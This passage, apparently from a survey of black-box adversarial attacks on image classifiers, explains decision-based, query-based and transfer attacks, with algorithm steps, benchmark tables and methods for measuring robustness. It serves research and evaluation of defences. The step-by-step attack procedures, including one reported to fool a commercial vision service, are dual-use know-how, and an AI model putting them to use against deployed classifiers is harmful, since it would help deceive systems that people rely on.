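1. Bisect the line between the original image and the current misclassified image to find a boundary point b.
2. Query N points scattered closely around b and use their labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
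3. Step from b in that direction, then return to step 1.

In its basic form, the estimate in step 2 is

v ≈ (1/N) · Σ φ(b + σ·u_k) · u_k

where u_1 to u_N are random directions, σ is a small step, and φ is +1 if the attack's goal is met at that point and −1 if not. Probes that land in the misclassified region pull v towards themselves, and the others push it away. The formula works only near the boundary, because elsewhere every probe returns the same label.

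In the two-pixel example, b is (0.417, 0.583), and the attacker draws the same two directions as in the previous section. The probe along (1.2, 0.5) gets the correct label, so it contributes (−1.2, −0.5). The probe along (−0.3, 1.0) is misclassified, so it contributes (−0.3, 1.0). Their average is (−0.75, 0.25), about 8 degrees from the true normal, (−2, 1). After a step of length 0.05 in the estimated direction and a new bisection, the distance to the original falls from 0.118 to 0.114; the smallest possible distance is 0.112.

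Two probes were enough because the image has two pixels and the draw was lucky. A photograph needs far more, and attacks often increase N as they approach the optimum, where they need better estimates. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump achieved smaller perturbations and higher success rates than the Boundary Attack and OPT. It also outperformed both against several defences on MNIST with the same number of queries.

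### RayS and approximate comparison

RayS, a 2020 untargeted ℓ∞ attack, searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, without estimating a gradient. Effective ℓ∞ perturbations tend to move every value by the full budget, so RayS considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. It starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, moving from large blocks to smaller ones. After each flip, it looks for the boundary along the new direction and keeps the flip if the boundary is nearer than before.

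*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) chooses between two directions by finding a radius at which only one of them changes the label. If both change it, the attacker tries a smaller radius, and if neither does, a larger one. The attacker therefore doesn't need the exact distance to the boundary along either direction.

The best radius to try is the median of the likely boundary distances. Suppose each of the two directions being compared has probability a of changing the label at the chosen radius, independently of the other. The probability that exactly one of them changes the label is 2a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at a = 1/2. The attacker then needs two attempts on average, or four queries, since each attempt takes two. RayS needed about ten queries for each bisection to a precision of 0.001. Boundary distances aren't independent, but ADBA-md, the version of the attack that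 uses the median, took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison in practice.

The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per model, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. For the two strongest attacks, it also gives the mean number of queries:

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 25.1% | 9.2% | 18.1% | 16.2% |
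| HopSkipJump | 29.5% | 12.7% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| Sign-OPT | 42.5% | 22.5% | 35.0% | 30.8% |
| RayS | 100%, 470 | 98.8%, 1,244 | 98.8%, 672 | 98.8%, 1,005 |
| ADBA-md | 100%, 198 | 99.5%, 686 | 99.8%, 377 | 99.7%, 629 |

Part of the gap between the older attacks and RayS is due to the norm. OPT and Sign-OPT look for a change with a small ℓ2 norm, which may still alter some pixels by more than 0.05.

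### Using the shape of the boundary

If the decision boundary were perfectly flat, an attacker who knew its normal could go straight from the original image to the nearest misclassified point. GeoDA (2020) relies on the boundary being almost flat near ordinary images. Where the boundary bends sharply, a straight line along the estimated normal may miss the misclassified region.

CGBA, a 2023 attack, searches along a semicircle. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and describes its geometry. The semicircle runs from the original image to the current boundary point b, in the plane that contains b and the estimated normal to the boundary. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than b is, so any of them that is misclassified is an improvement. The arc starts among correctly classified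 images and ends at the boundary, and the attack bisects the angle to find where the label changes.

The semicircle is a good choice because, on a flat boundary, it leads the search to the boundary point nearest to the original image. The arc meets the boundary at b and at a second point, c. An angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle, so the line from the original image to c is perpendicular to the line from c to b. The second line lies in the boundary, so c is the nearest point. On a curved boundary, c is no longer exactly the nearest point, but the search still can't increase the distance. A variant called CGBA-H, meant for sharply curved boundaries, starts searching near b, where it is more likely to find misclassified images.

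The Triangle Attack (2022) forms a triangle from the original image, the current adversarial example and a new candidate. It chooses the triangle's angles so that the candidate is closer to the original than the current example is, then checks the predicted label to see whether the candidate is still adversarial. It does not need to estimate the normal to the decision boundary or use bisection to reach the boundary.

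Attacks that depend on the shape of the decision boundary do well on some models and badly on others. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, ran five attacks for 30,000 queries on 200 ImageNet images per model. CGBA-H produced the smallest perturbations on a vision transformer and on VGG-16 but the largest on ResNet-50, where they were about three times the size of HopSkipJump's, measured over the whole run. Their own attack, DACES, makes no assumption about the boundary. It samples a population of perturbations, keeps the smallest ones that work, and samples the next population around them. DACES had the best average on ImageNet, but HopSkipJump and CGBA-H both did better on CIFAR-100.

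The attacks' results also differ from image to image. When Duwe and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each ImageNet image, the average ℓ2 length was 1.44, compared with 2.26 when they excluded DACES. A developer who tests a model with a single label-only attack may therefore overestimate how far images are from the model's decision boundary.

### Momentum and help from other models

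Xu and colleagues kept Sign-OPT's objective but changed how the attack updates its search direction. Their ARS-OPT adds momentum. It tracks the general trend of earlier updates and estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current direction. A second version, PARS-OPT, also computes gradients from models that the attacker holds locally and tests those directions along with random ones. A third, ARS-OPT-S, uses no local models. It draws its random directions at a resolution of 56 × 56, which reduces the number of values in each from 268,203 to 9,408.

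They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v4. The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbation, so lower is better:

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 32.95 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 27.53 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 20.00 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 24.02 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 15.37 |
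| PARS-OPT, two local models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 17.23 |

A length of 3.05 on images of this size is equivalent to changing every value by about 1.5 steps out of 255, and a length of 48.23 is equivalent to changing every value by about 24 steps.

Momentum alone helped little in untargeted attacks on this model, where ARS-OPT finished slightly behind Sign-OPT. It helped more in targeted attacks and against Swin Transformer, a vision transformer. The local models helped most when few queries were available, but in targeted attacks, searching at low resolution helped more than using two local models.

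The local models made a larger difference against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT with two local models had reduced the perturbation to within the chosen ℓ2 limit for 78.8% of images, compared with 30.7% for ARS-OPT and 19.4% for Sign-OPT.

### Finding a direction that reaches the target class

RayS can start from an arbitrary sign pattern because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. When the target is one specific class among 1,000, most directions never reach the region the model assigns to that class. *GuidedRay* reports that RayS had no targeted successes on ImageNet within 5,000 queries.

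GuidedRay gets its starting direction from an image of the target class. It subtracts the original image from this image and keeps only the sign of each difference. Because it discards the sizes of the differences, the direction often fails to reach the target class. On ImageNet, 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at some distance, compared with 0.5% of directions taken from an image of another class.

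GuidedRay generates many variants of the picture by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It tests each direction with a single query, at the same ℓ2 distance from the original as the altered picture. This can reject a direction that would have worked at another distance, but it avoids a full search for each candidate. Once a direction passes, GuidedRay refines it with the RayS procedure.

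On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of images, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier attack and 38.9% for RayS. On ImageNet it succeeded on 40.2%, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump, and its success rate rose to 77.4% when it had 30 images of the target class instead of one. The ImageNet tests used a budget of 0.2, four times the budget in the ADBA experiments. Adversarial training remained effective on CIFAR-10, limiting GuidedRay to 5.7% of images and every other attack tested to at most 1.3%.

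### Searching in a latent space

Khine and colleagues moved the CGBA search from pixels to the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction blurs fine detail. To cancel most of this blur, their attack, LGC, reconstructs both the altered latent and the original latent, then adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original image.

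In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, LGC's perturbations had a mean ℓ2 length of 12.8 after 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump, the best older attack in that test, reached 21.6, which is 1.7 times as long. Across the six models in the main ImageNet and Places365 experiments, HopSkipJump's perturbations were 1.7 to 2.9 times as long as LGC's. CGBA reached 77.9 on the ResNet-50, about six times LGC's length, but it was a weak baseline for this task because it had hardly improved from 88.5 after 1,000 queries.

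LGC's perturbations are also less visible than their length suggests. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1, images from its targeted attacks scored 0.960, while those from HopSkipJump's scored 0.726. But in untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, CGBA found shorter perturbations than LGC (1.71 against 3.10).

The targeted version of LGC may need more than labels. If the encoded starting picture falls outside the target class, LGC corrects it with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. A label-only attacker can't compute that gradient on the target model and would need another model for this step.

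### What a hidden score is worth

In the comparison by Suya and colleagues mentioned earlier, the label-only attack SignFlip mostly outperformed two attacks that used the top score, a version of NES and an adapted Square Attack. All the attacks were targeted, with a limit of 100,000 queries. SignFlip randomly flips the signs of some values in the perturbation, shrinks it, and checks whether the model still predicts the target label.

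The top score is hard to use in a targeted attack because it gives the target class's score only while that class is ranked first. Both score-based methods must therefore start from an image of the target class and move towards the original while keeping the target label. Square Attack loses its usual advantage because its early images are far outside the budget. Suya and colleagues had to add a rule that, after ten failed attempts in a row, lowered the score required before the perturbation could be reduced.

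When a model provider returns only the highest score, an untargeted attack can still see the correct class's score, because that class ranks first until the attack succeeds. Many attacks designed for full score access can use this score without modification, so hiding the other scores gives little protection against untargeted attacks.

Hiding all the scores gives more protection, but less than it once did. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and the same query limit, Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception-v3. ADBA-md, which uses only the predicted label, averaged 686 and 377. These averages come from separate experiments, so the ratios of about nine and two are rough. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues cited, even 686 queries would cost about $1.65.

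Targeted attacks are still much harder without scores. SignFlip's success rate at 10,000 queries was about 20%, compared with nearly 100% for attacks with access to every score. A provider can reasonably hide scores to make such attacks need more queries, but the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker with enough queries can find them. The extra queries may also make the attacker easier to notice, since bisection sends the service a run of nearly identical images.

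## Attacks that add a substitute model

An attacker who has a substitute model similar to the target can do much of the search on it without querying the target. The simplest method is the transfer attack, which *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes in two steps. The attacker uses the substitute's gradients to find the perturbation within the budget that most increases the substitute's error, then sends the altered image to the target. The target often misclassifies the image too, even if the two models have very different architectures, as long as they perform the same task.

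### Why adversarial examples transfer

Models that learn the same task tend to react to the same changes. In the two-pixel example, the target's margin was 0.25 + 2·(p − 0.50) − (q − 0.50). Suppose the attacker holds a substitute whose margin is

0.15 + (p − 0.50) − (q − 0.50)

The coefficients differ in size but have the same signs, so lowering p and raising q reduces both margins. With ε = 0.10, an attack on the substitute ends at (0.40, 0.60), where both margins are −0.05. A substitute with the margin 0.15 + 1.5·(p − 0.50) + 0.5·(q − 0.50) would have the wrong sign for the second pixel, q. The attack would then lower q instead of raising it and end at (0.40, 0.40), which fools the substitute but leaves the target's margin at 0.15.

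Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto designed GFCS, an attack that follows a substitute's gradients, on the assumption that image classifiers learn similar functions. With a ResNet-152 as the substitute, GFCS fooled a VGG-16 on 99.9% of ImageNet images, with a median of six queries. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes failed transfer to differences in where models' decision boundaries lie and in how their inner layers represent the same image.

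Continuing an attack after it fools the substitute can also help it fool the target. In the first example, the substitute misclassifies the image once both pixels have moved by more than 0.075, but the target does so only after 0.083. Suya and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet. Their targeted attacks fooled the substitutes almost immediately, but running one attack well past the usual 40 steps raised its success rate on the target from under 20% to nearly 80%. They found no reliable way to tell when to stop. Against one adversarially trained model, success peaked after about ten steps while the loss on the substitutes kept rising.

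### What weakens transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a large number of transfer attacks under the same conditions. The table shows how often different models misclassified images that the attacks had altered to fool a ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255:

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained model |
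|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| The same in ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on the other models, because the perturbation overfitted to ResNet-50. Momentum reduces this overfitting. MEF looks for perturbations that still work when changed slightly, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image.

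The last column shows the effect of adversarial training. Even the weakest attacks have success rates of about 40% there, so much of that figure is probably the model's ordinary error. Targeted attacks are easier to interpret because a model rarely picks one particular wrong class by accident. Of the 25 that Wang and colleagues ran, 24 succeeded against the adversarially trained model on at most 0.3% of images. The exception was OPS, which succeeded on 45.2%, an odd result because it reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that transfer also depends on how closely the substitute's robustness matches the target's.

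*Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) tested how the substitutes' training data affects a targeted Boundary Attack on ImageNet. After 10,000 queries, the median ℓ2 perturbation was 3.76 when four ordinary ImageNet models guided the attack, 8.39 with five models trained only on 100 unrelated classes, and 27.05 with no substitute. The substitutes trained on unrelated classes were less useful, but still far better than none. Part of the gap between the two sets of substitutes may be due to architecture, since the five models were all ResNet-18s and the other four were of different kinds.

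A shortage of data matters less if the data comes from the same source as the target's training set. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) presents an attack that uses several checkpoints saved while training one model as an ensemble. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, the attack averaged 98.4% success against its targets.

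### Obtaining a substitute

Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute on labels from the target, but Suya and colleagues report that such methods fail on complex image tasks. Newer methods for copying a model train a generator to produce the queries. The attacker uses the target's labels for these queries to improve both the copy and the generator. One such method, DisGUIDE, used at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. The attacker makes these queries only once and can reuse the copy for any number of images.

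Most recent attacks use pretrained models from the internet instead of training a substitute. But the substitute must have learned something relevant. When Tashiro and colleagues tried networks with random weights, their method lost its advantage.

### Starting from a transferred example

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, combined transfer attacks with query attacks. The attacker first sends the target an adversarial example made on local models. If that example fails, the attacker starts a query attack from it, and can use the labels the target returns to tune the local models for later images.

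If a share t of the images transfers and the rest need m queries each on average, the mean cost is about

1 + (1 − t)·m

With t = 0.8 and m = 2,000, this is 401 queries per image. Most of the savings come from images that need no search.

### Using the substitute's gradients as directions

A substitute can also suggest which changes to test. Tashiro and colleagues proposed output diversified sampling (ODS), which computes the direction

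v = ∇(w · g(x)) / ‖∇(w · g(x))‖

Here g(x) is the list of the substitute's raw class scores, before they are scaled to add up to 1, and w contains one random number between −1 and 1 for each class. The gradient is taken with respect to the image. For the stop-sign classifier, w = (−0.8, 0.6, 0.1) gives a direction that tends to lower "stop" and raise "yield". Each new w gives a new direction without any queries to the target. The attacker queries the target only to check whether a step along v, or the opposite step, helps.

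ODS directions work better than random noise because random noise barely changes a classifier's scores. Directions computed on a VGG-19 spread the outputs of a ResNet-50 about ten times as widely as random noise does. In SimBA, replacing cosine waves with ODS directions from four substitutes cut the average number of queries from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones.

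ODS-RGF uses the same directions to estimate the target's gradient. The underlying method, RGF, measures slopes along random directions, much as NES does. In targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, directions from a single ResNet-34 raised RGF's success rate from 25.0% to 92.0%.

### BASES: adjusting the weights of an ensemble

An image that fools several substitutes at once is more likely to fool an unknown model. BASES, which Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, uses the target's scores to decide how much each substitute should count:

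1. Give each of the N substitutes a weight of 1/N.
2. Find a perturbation within the budget that minimises w_1·L_1 + … + w_N·L_N, where L_i is the attack loss on substitute i and w_i is its weight. Send the altered image to the target, and stop if the attack succeeds.
3. Pick one substitute. Make one set of weights with its weight slightly higher and another with it slightly lower, and rescale both sets to add up to 1.
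4. Compute a perturbation for each set and query the target with both images.
5. Keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the target, and return to step 3 with another substitute.

With 20 substitutes, the attacker searches over 20 numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values. Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet models with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. BASES had a limit of 50 queries and the other attacks 500. Each cell gives the mean number of queries, with the success rate in brackets:

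| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 261 (49.0%) | 266 (49.7%) | 270 (42.7%) |
| GFCS | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| BASES | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |

BASES also fooled Google's Cloud Vision service. The attack takes more local computation, and generating each image with 20 substitutes takes about 18 seconds on one graphics card. The ensemble included close relatives of all three targets: two other VGG networks, two other DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt.

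### Giving every attack the same substitutes

Tashiro and colleagues reported that attacks with ODS needed fewer queries than Square Attack, then the strongest score-based attack without substitutes. The ODS attacks used four substitutes, so the comparison could not show whether the improvement came from the method or just from having the extra models.

Suya and colleagues tested this by allowing every attack the same four substitutes. Their Hybrid-Square first sends an adversarial example made on the substitutes, then runs Square Attack on the images where it failed. The results are for targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05:

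| Attack | Use of the substitutes | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | first attempt | 100% | 117 |

This overturned the claim that ODS-RGF was the best attack in this setting. ODS-RGF beats plain Square Attack, but an attacker with the same four models can do about ten times better by combining two older methods. The idea of combining them came from the 2019 hybrid attack, which predates ODS-RGF.

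The table doesn't show which method is better for images that fail to transfer, because Suya and colleagues did not give ODS-RGF a transferred first attempt, although Tashiro and colleagues had combined it with a transfer attack in another test. The table also covers only targeted ℓ∞ attacks. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, Square Attack had already beaten ODS-RGF without any substitutes (60 queries against 78). Under an ℓ2 budget, ODS-RGF's lead over plain Square Attack was much larger (1,285 queries against 11,647 in targeted attacks), but nobody tested the hybrid there.

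### Do the target's answers help?

Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) questioned in *TransferBench* whether ensemble-based attacks need feedback from the target. Their benchmark covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some where the substitutes resemble the target, some where they come from different model families, and some where the target is a robust model. The baselines include attacks that send no queries and a "naive average" that gives every substitute equal weight.

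Using queries to refine the attack brought little or no benefit. Brau and colleagues report that it never beat the naive average, and that an attacker did better by leaving the weights unchanged and using queries only to check whether an attempt had worked. Success depended mostly on how similar the substitutes were to the target, and it fell sharply when the substitutes came from a different model family.

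This need not conflict with the Hybrid-Square result. BASES uses queries to choose among perturbations that its substitutes can produce, while Hybrid-Square uses them to search the pixels directly and can succeed even when no transferred example works. Suya and colleagues also followed a setup that allowed up to 60,000 queries per image, whereas TransferBench examines attacks that are said to succeed with only a few.

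The two results are also consistent on how much the first attempt matters. If the images that failed to transfer were of average difficulty for Square Attack, the formula above gives 117 = 1 + (1 − t)·2,317, so about 95% of images transferred on the first attempt. The original four substitutes included a ResNet-34, which is closely related to the ResNet-50 target. With less similar models, far fewer images would probably transfer and the average number of queries would rise.

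TransferBench does conflict with Cai and colleagues' explanation for BASES. Against VGG-19, BASES succeeded on 54% of images at the first query and on 96% after 50. They attribute the rise to the adjusted weights. But each query also tries a new perturbation, and repeated attempts alone could produce the same rise. If each of the 49 later attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, the total would also reach 96%.

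Another experiment by Cai and colleagues supports this second explanation. They recorded the perturbations that BASES produced while attacking VGG-19, then tried them in order on six other models that returned only labels. Although the weights had been adjusted for VGG-19, the attack fooled five of the six models on almost every image. On the sixth, a vision transformer, success rose from 18% to 63%. Trying varied perturbations thus seems to explain much of BASES's success, although this experiment had no control with randomly chosen weights.

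TransferBench is harder to reconcile with the good results for GFCS and SimBA with ODS, which also search the pixels. Brau and colleagues include both methods and conclude that current methods do worse than the baselines in every scenario. Pixel searches usually need dozens to thousands of queries, so this finding may not hold for attackers with large query budgets.

### Biased comparisons

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also casts doubt on elaborate ways of weighting an ensemble. They attacked four convolutional networks together and tested the images on nine other models, five of them with defences. None of these attacks queries the target. The average success rates on the nine models were:

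| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52.2% |
| AdaEA, adaptive weights | 52.6% |
| SMER, learned weights | 51.7% |
| SVRE, gradients corrected for variance | 51.4% |
| CWA, flat regions shared by the models | 43.2% |
| MBA, many sampled variants of the models | 63.0% |

These figures give little support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive methods outperform equal weighting. AdaEA's lead is only 0.4 points, and three of the more complex methods did worse than equal weighting. The clear improvement came from MBA, which adds more varied models. This fits TransferBench's finding that the choice of substitutes matters most.

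Wang and colleagues also found that some newer attacks fail to beat older ones. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each gradient using those of nearby images, averaged 52.7% across all 13 test models, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reached 36.3% and 39.9%. They attribute this to unfair comparisons. For example, some papers compared attacks that transform the image with only those that modify the gradient, which are usually weaker. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, a 2023 benchmark, had already warned about unfair comparisons and too narrow a choice of models.

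Some sources of bias are easy to miss. Two papers may both attack a "ResNet-50" but use different versions of its weights, and the newer version in a popular software library is more robust. Many researchers also test perturbations at full numerical precision, but a real attacker usually has to save the image to a file, which rounds every pixel value.

Computing time can also change how transfer attacks rank. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of steps, even if one takes much longer per step. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM had been slightly behind SMI-FGSM after equal numbers of steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and came out ahead with equal time.

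## How robustness to an attack is measured

Most robustness tests report either robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Attack success rate measures one particular attack on that model, as the share of correctly classified images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its budgets. Both depend on test conditions that differ from paper to paper.

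### Two formulas and how they relate

For n test images x_i with correct labels y_i,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(label(x_i + δ) = y_i) ]

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Because of the minimum, a single harmful perturbation is enough to make an image count as 0. For an attack,

attack success rate = images fooled within the budgets / images classified correctly before the attack

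Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 360 of those 900. The attack's success rate is 40%. The model still classifies 540 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 54%, which is 90% × (1 − 0.40).

The denominator matters. If a paper counts every misclassified image as a success, an attack that changes nothing would score 10% on this model.

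Attacks without a fixed ε need a different measure, because an attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing it with a picture of something else. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore recommend reporting the mean or median perturbation size for these attacks.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

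The attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the 540 surviving images, so the result shows only that robust accuracy on the tested images is at most 54%.

There are too many possible perturbations to test them all. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 stored values, which allows up to about 10^3,780 different images. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

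A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the model's label for a given image, so it gives a lower bound on robustness. The two-pixel example can be certified by hand. Its margin is 0.25 + 2·(p − 0.50) − (q − 0.50), and an attacker can reduce it by at most 3ε, by lowering p by ε and raising q by ε. For any ε below 0.083 the margin stays positive, so every attack must fail.

A deep network is not a simple weighted sum, so a verifier usually computes a cautious estimate of the worst case. It may fail to certify an image that has no adversarial examples. If it certifies 300 of the 1,000 images, then

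certified accuracy (30%) ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack (54%)

and the status of the other 240 images remains unknown.

Certificates also have drawbacks. Each proof covers only the image it was computed for, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that verifying even modestly sized networks was often intractable. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, does scale to larger networks. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it requires a lot of computation, and the perturbations it can rule out are typically smaller than those that people fail to notice. For most models, the only evidence at realistic perturbation budgets is therefore an upper bound on robustness.

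Running several attacks can tighten the upper bound if the evaluator counts an image as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools it on images 31 to 70. The model is 60% accurate under each attack, but it classifies only 30 images correctly under both. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure, although they say the strongest single attack often comes close to it.

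### What two figures must have in common

Two results are comparable only if seven conditions match. Most of the examples below come from attacks described in earlier sections:

| Condition | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Norm | On Inception-v3, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and on 7.1% with an ℓ2 budget of 5 |
| ε | With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing |
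| Goal | SimBA with directions from four substitutes averaged 242 queries in untargeted attacks and 3,503 in targeted ones |
| Feedback | The targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues took a median of 11,550 queries with all scores and about 2.7 million with labels only |
| Query budget | ARS-OPT-S reached a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 25.02 after 2,000 queries and 3.92 after 10,000 |
| Images | Bandits averaged 1,117 queries on all the images it fooled and 703 on those that NES also fooled |
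| Attacker's data | GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet images with one picture of the target class and on 77.4% with 30 |

To break a defence, an attack must also stay within the conditions under which the designers said the defence would work. If they claimed robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger ℓ2 change doesn't refute the claim, even if its ℓ∞ change is tiny. Carlini and colleagues consider such a result useful because it shows that the defence may have little practical value, but they don't count it as a break.

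### Counting the queries of failed attacks

Many papers report the average number of queries over successful attacks only. This favours attacks that succeed only on easy images. Suppose that two attacks each try 100 images with a limit of 5,000 queries per image:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images fooled | 50 | 90 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 100 | 400 |
| Mean queries, each failure counted as 5,000 | 2,550 | 860 |
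| Total queries per fooled image | 5,100 | 956 |

Leaving failures out of the average makes attack A look four times as efficient as B. But A also spent 5,000 queries on each of the 50 images it failed to fool, so its average over all 100 images is (50 · 100 + 50 · 5,000) / 100 = 2,550, compared with (90 · 400 + 10 · 5,000) / 100 = 860 for B. The last row is the most relevant to an attacker who pays for every query.

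Counting each failed attack as having used the full query limit makes the average depend on that limit. With a limit of 500, A would average 300 queries and B 410, although B would still fool 40 more images. The two averages are equal at a limit of 775.

Plotting success against queries avoids having to choose a limit. The curve shows S(q), the share of images that the attack has fooled within q queries. A's curve jumps to 50% at 100 queries and then stays flat, while B's stays at zero until 400 queries and then jumps to 90%. A is therefore better for limits from 100 to 399 queries, and B is better from 400 on. The averages can also be computed from the curve. The mean number of queries, with each failure counted as the full limit, is the area above the curve up to that limit. For A, with a limit of 5,000, it is 100 · 1 + 4,900 · 0.5 = 2,550.

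Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting a similar curve of accuracy against ε, which can expose faulty attacks. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under attack should never rise as ε grows. If it does, or if it stays above chance at very large budgets, the attack isn't working properly.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images the model could face, so another sample would give a somewhat different result. If the measured rate is p on n images, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side:

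| Measured rate | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ± 6.9 points | ± 3.1 points |
| 90% | ± 4.2 points | ± 1.9 points |

The formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack fails on every image, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% with 200 images or 0.3% with 1,000.

The difference between two rates measured on separate samples has about 1.4 times the uncertainty of a single rate. When both rates are near 50%, two attacks tested on 200 images each must differ by almost 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even with 500 images, STROKE's lead over IMPACT on ResNet-50, 92.8% against 90.0%, is inconclusive because it is smaller than the 3.5 points that this calculation requires.

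Testing both methods on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that look at web pages, a defence was 90.00% accurate on 200 inputs, with an interval from 85.75% to 93.75%, and 90.25% accurate without one of its components. The interval for the difference ran from −1.75 to +1.25 points, far narrower than two separate samples would give.

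A larger test set reduces only sampling error. If the attack is weak, the measured robustness will be too high even with a million test images.

### Longer runs, equal time and hard settings

Suya and colleagues make three recommendations about how to compare attacks, based mainly on experiments with 11 transfer attacks.

Suya and colleagues advise running each attack until its success rate levels off. Targeted transfer attacks often stop after 40 steps, a number they call arbitrary, and most of the 11 attacks improved when run for 100. With a longer run, SMIMI-FGSM's success rate rose from about 75% to about 85%, and MIDI-FGSM's rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. MIDI-FGSM's longer run still took less time than 40 steps of the slower Admix-FGSM.

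As a simple check, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate changes. They point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. But extra steps can make a transfer attack less successful, as the previous section showed, so the whole curve of success rate against steps is more informative than its endpoint.

Suya and colleagues also recommend giving attacks equal running time instead of equal numbers of steps. This reversed the order of MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM, as described earlier, and widened MIDI-FGSM's small lead over Admix-FGSM. Running time depends on the hardware, so such results are harder to reproduce on other machines. For query attacks, they propose reporting both running time and the number of queries. Both matter because an attack such as BASES can keep its query count low by doing a lot of local computation.

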